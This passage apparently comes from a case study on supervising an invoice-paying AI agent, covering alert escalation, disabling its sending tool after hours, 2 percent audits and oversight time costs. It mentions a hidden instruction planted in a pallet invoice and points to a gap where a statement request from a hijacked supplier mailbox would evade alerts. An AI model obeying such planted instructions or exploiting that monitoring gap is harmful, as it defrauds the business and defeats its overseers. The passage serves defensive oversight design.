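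If nobody acknowledges one of Clarke's alerts in time, it goes to the deputy. Outside working hours, the software switches off the agent's sending tool at once and leaves the decision for the morning. The agent can keep creating payment tasks, because the payments aren't made until the next working day.

Haas also audits 2 percent of ordinary runs and every unusual one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users of agents must pursue their own goal and oversee the agent at the same time. Lind needs the invoices paid, so the audit should be done by someone who doesn't have to clear that day's backlog.

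On rough assumptions, the plan takes about 22 hours a month, including time spent on the detector's false alarms. Approving every action, at eight seconds each, would take about 44 hours. If the agent followed the hidden request in the pallet invoice, Clarke would get an alert as soon as it tried to open the price agreement. But if the wholesaler permits requests for account statements, a request from a supplier's hijacked mailbox would not trigger an alert, and the run would have only a 2 percent chance of being audited.
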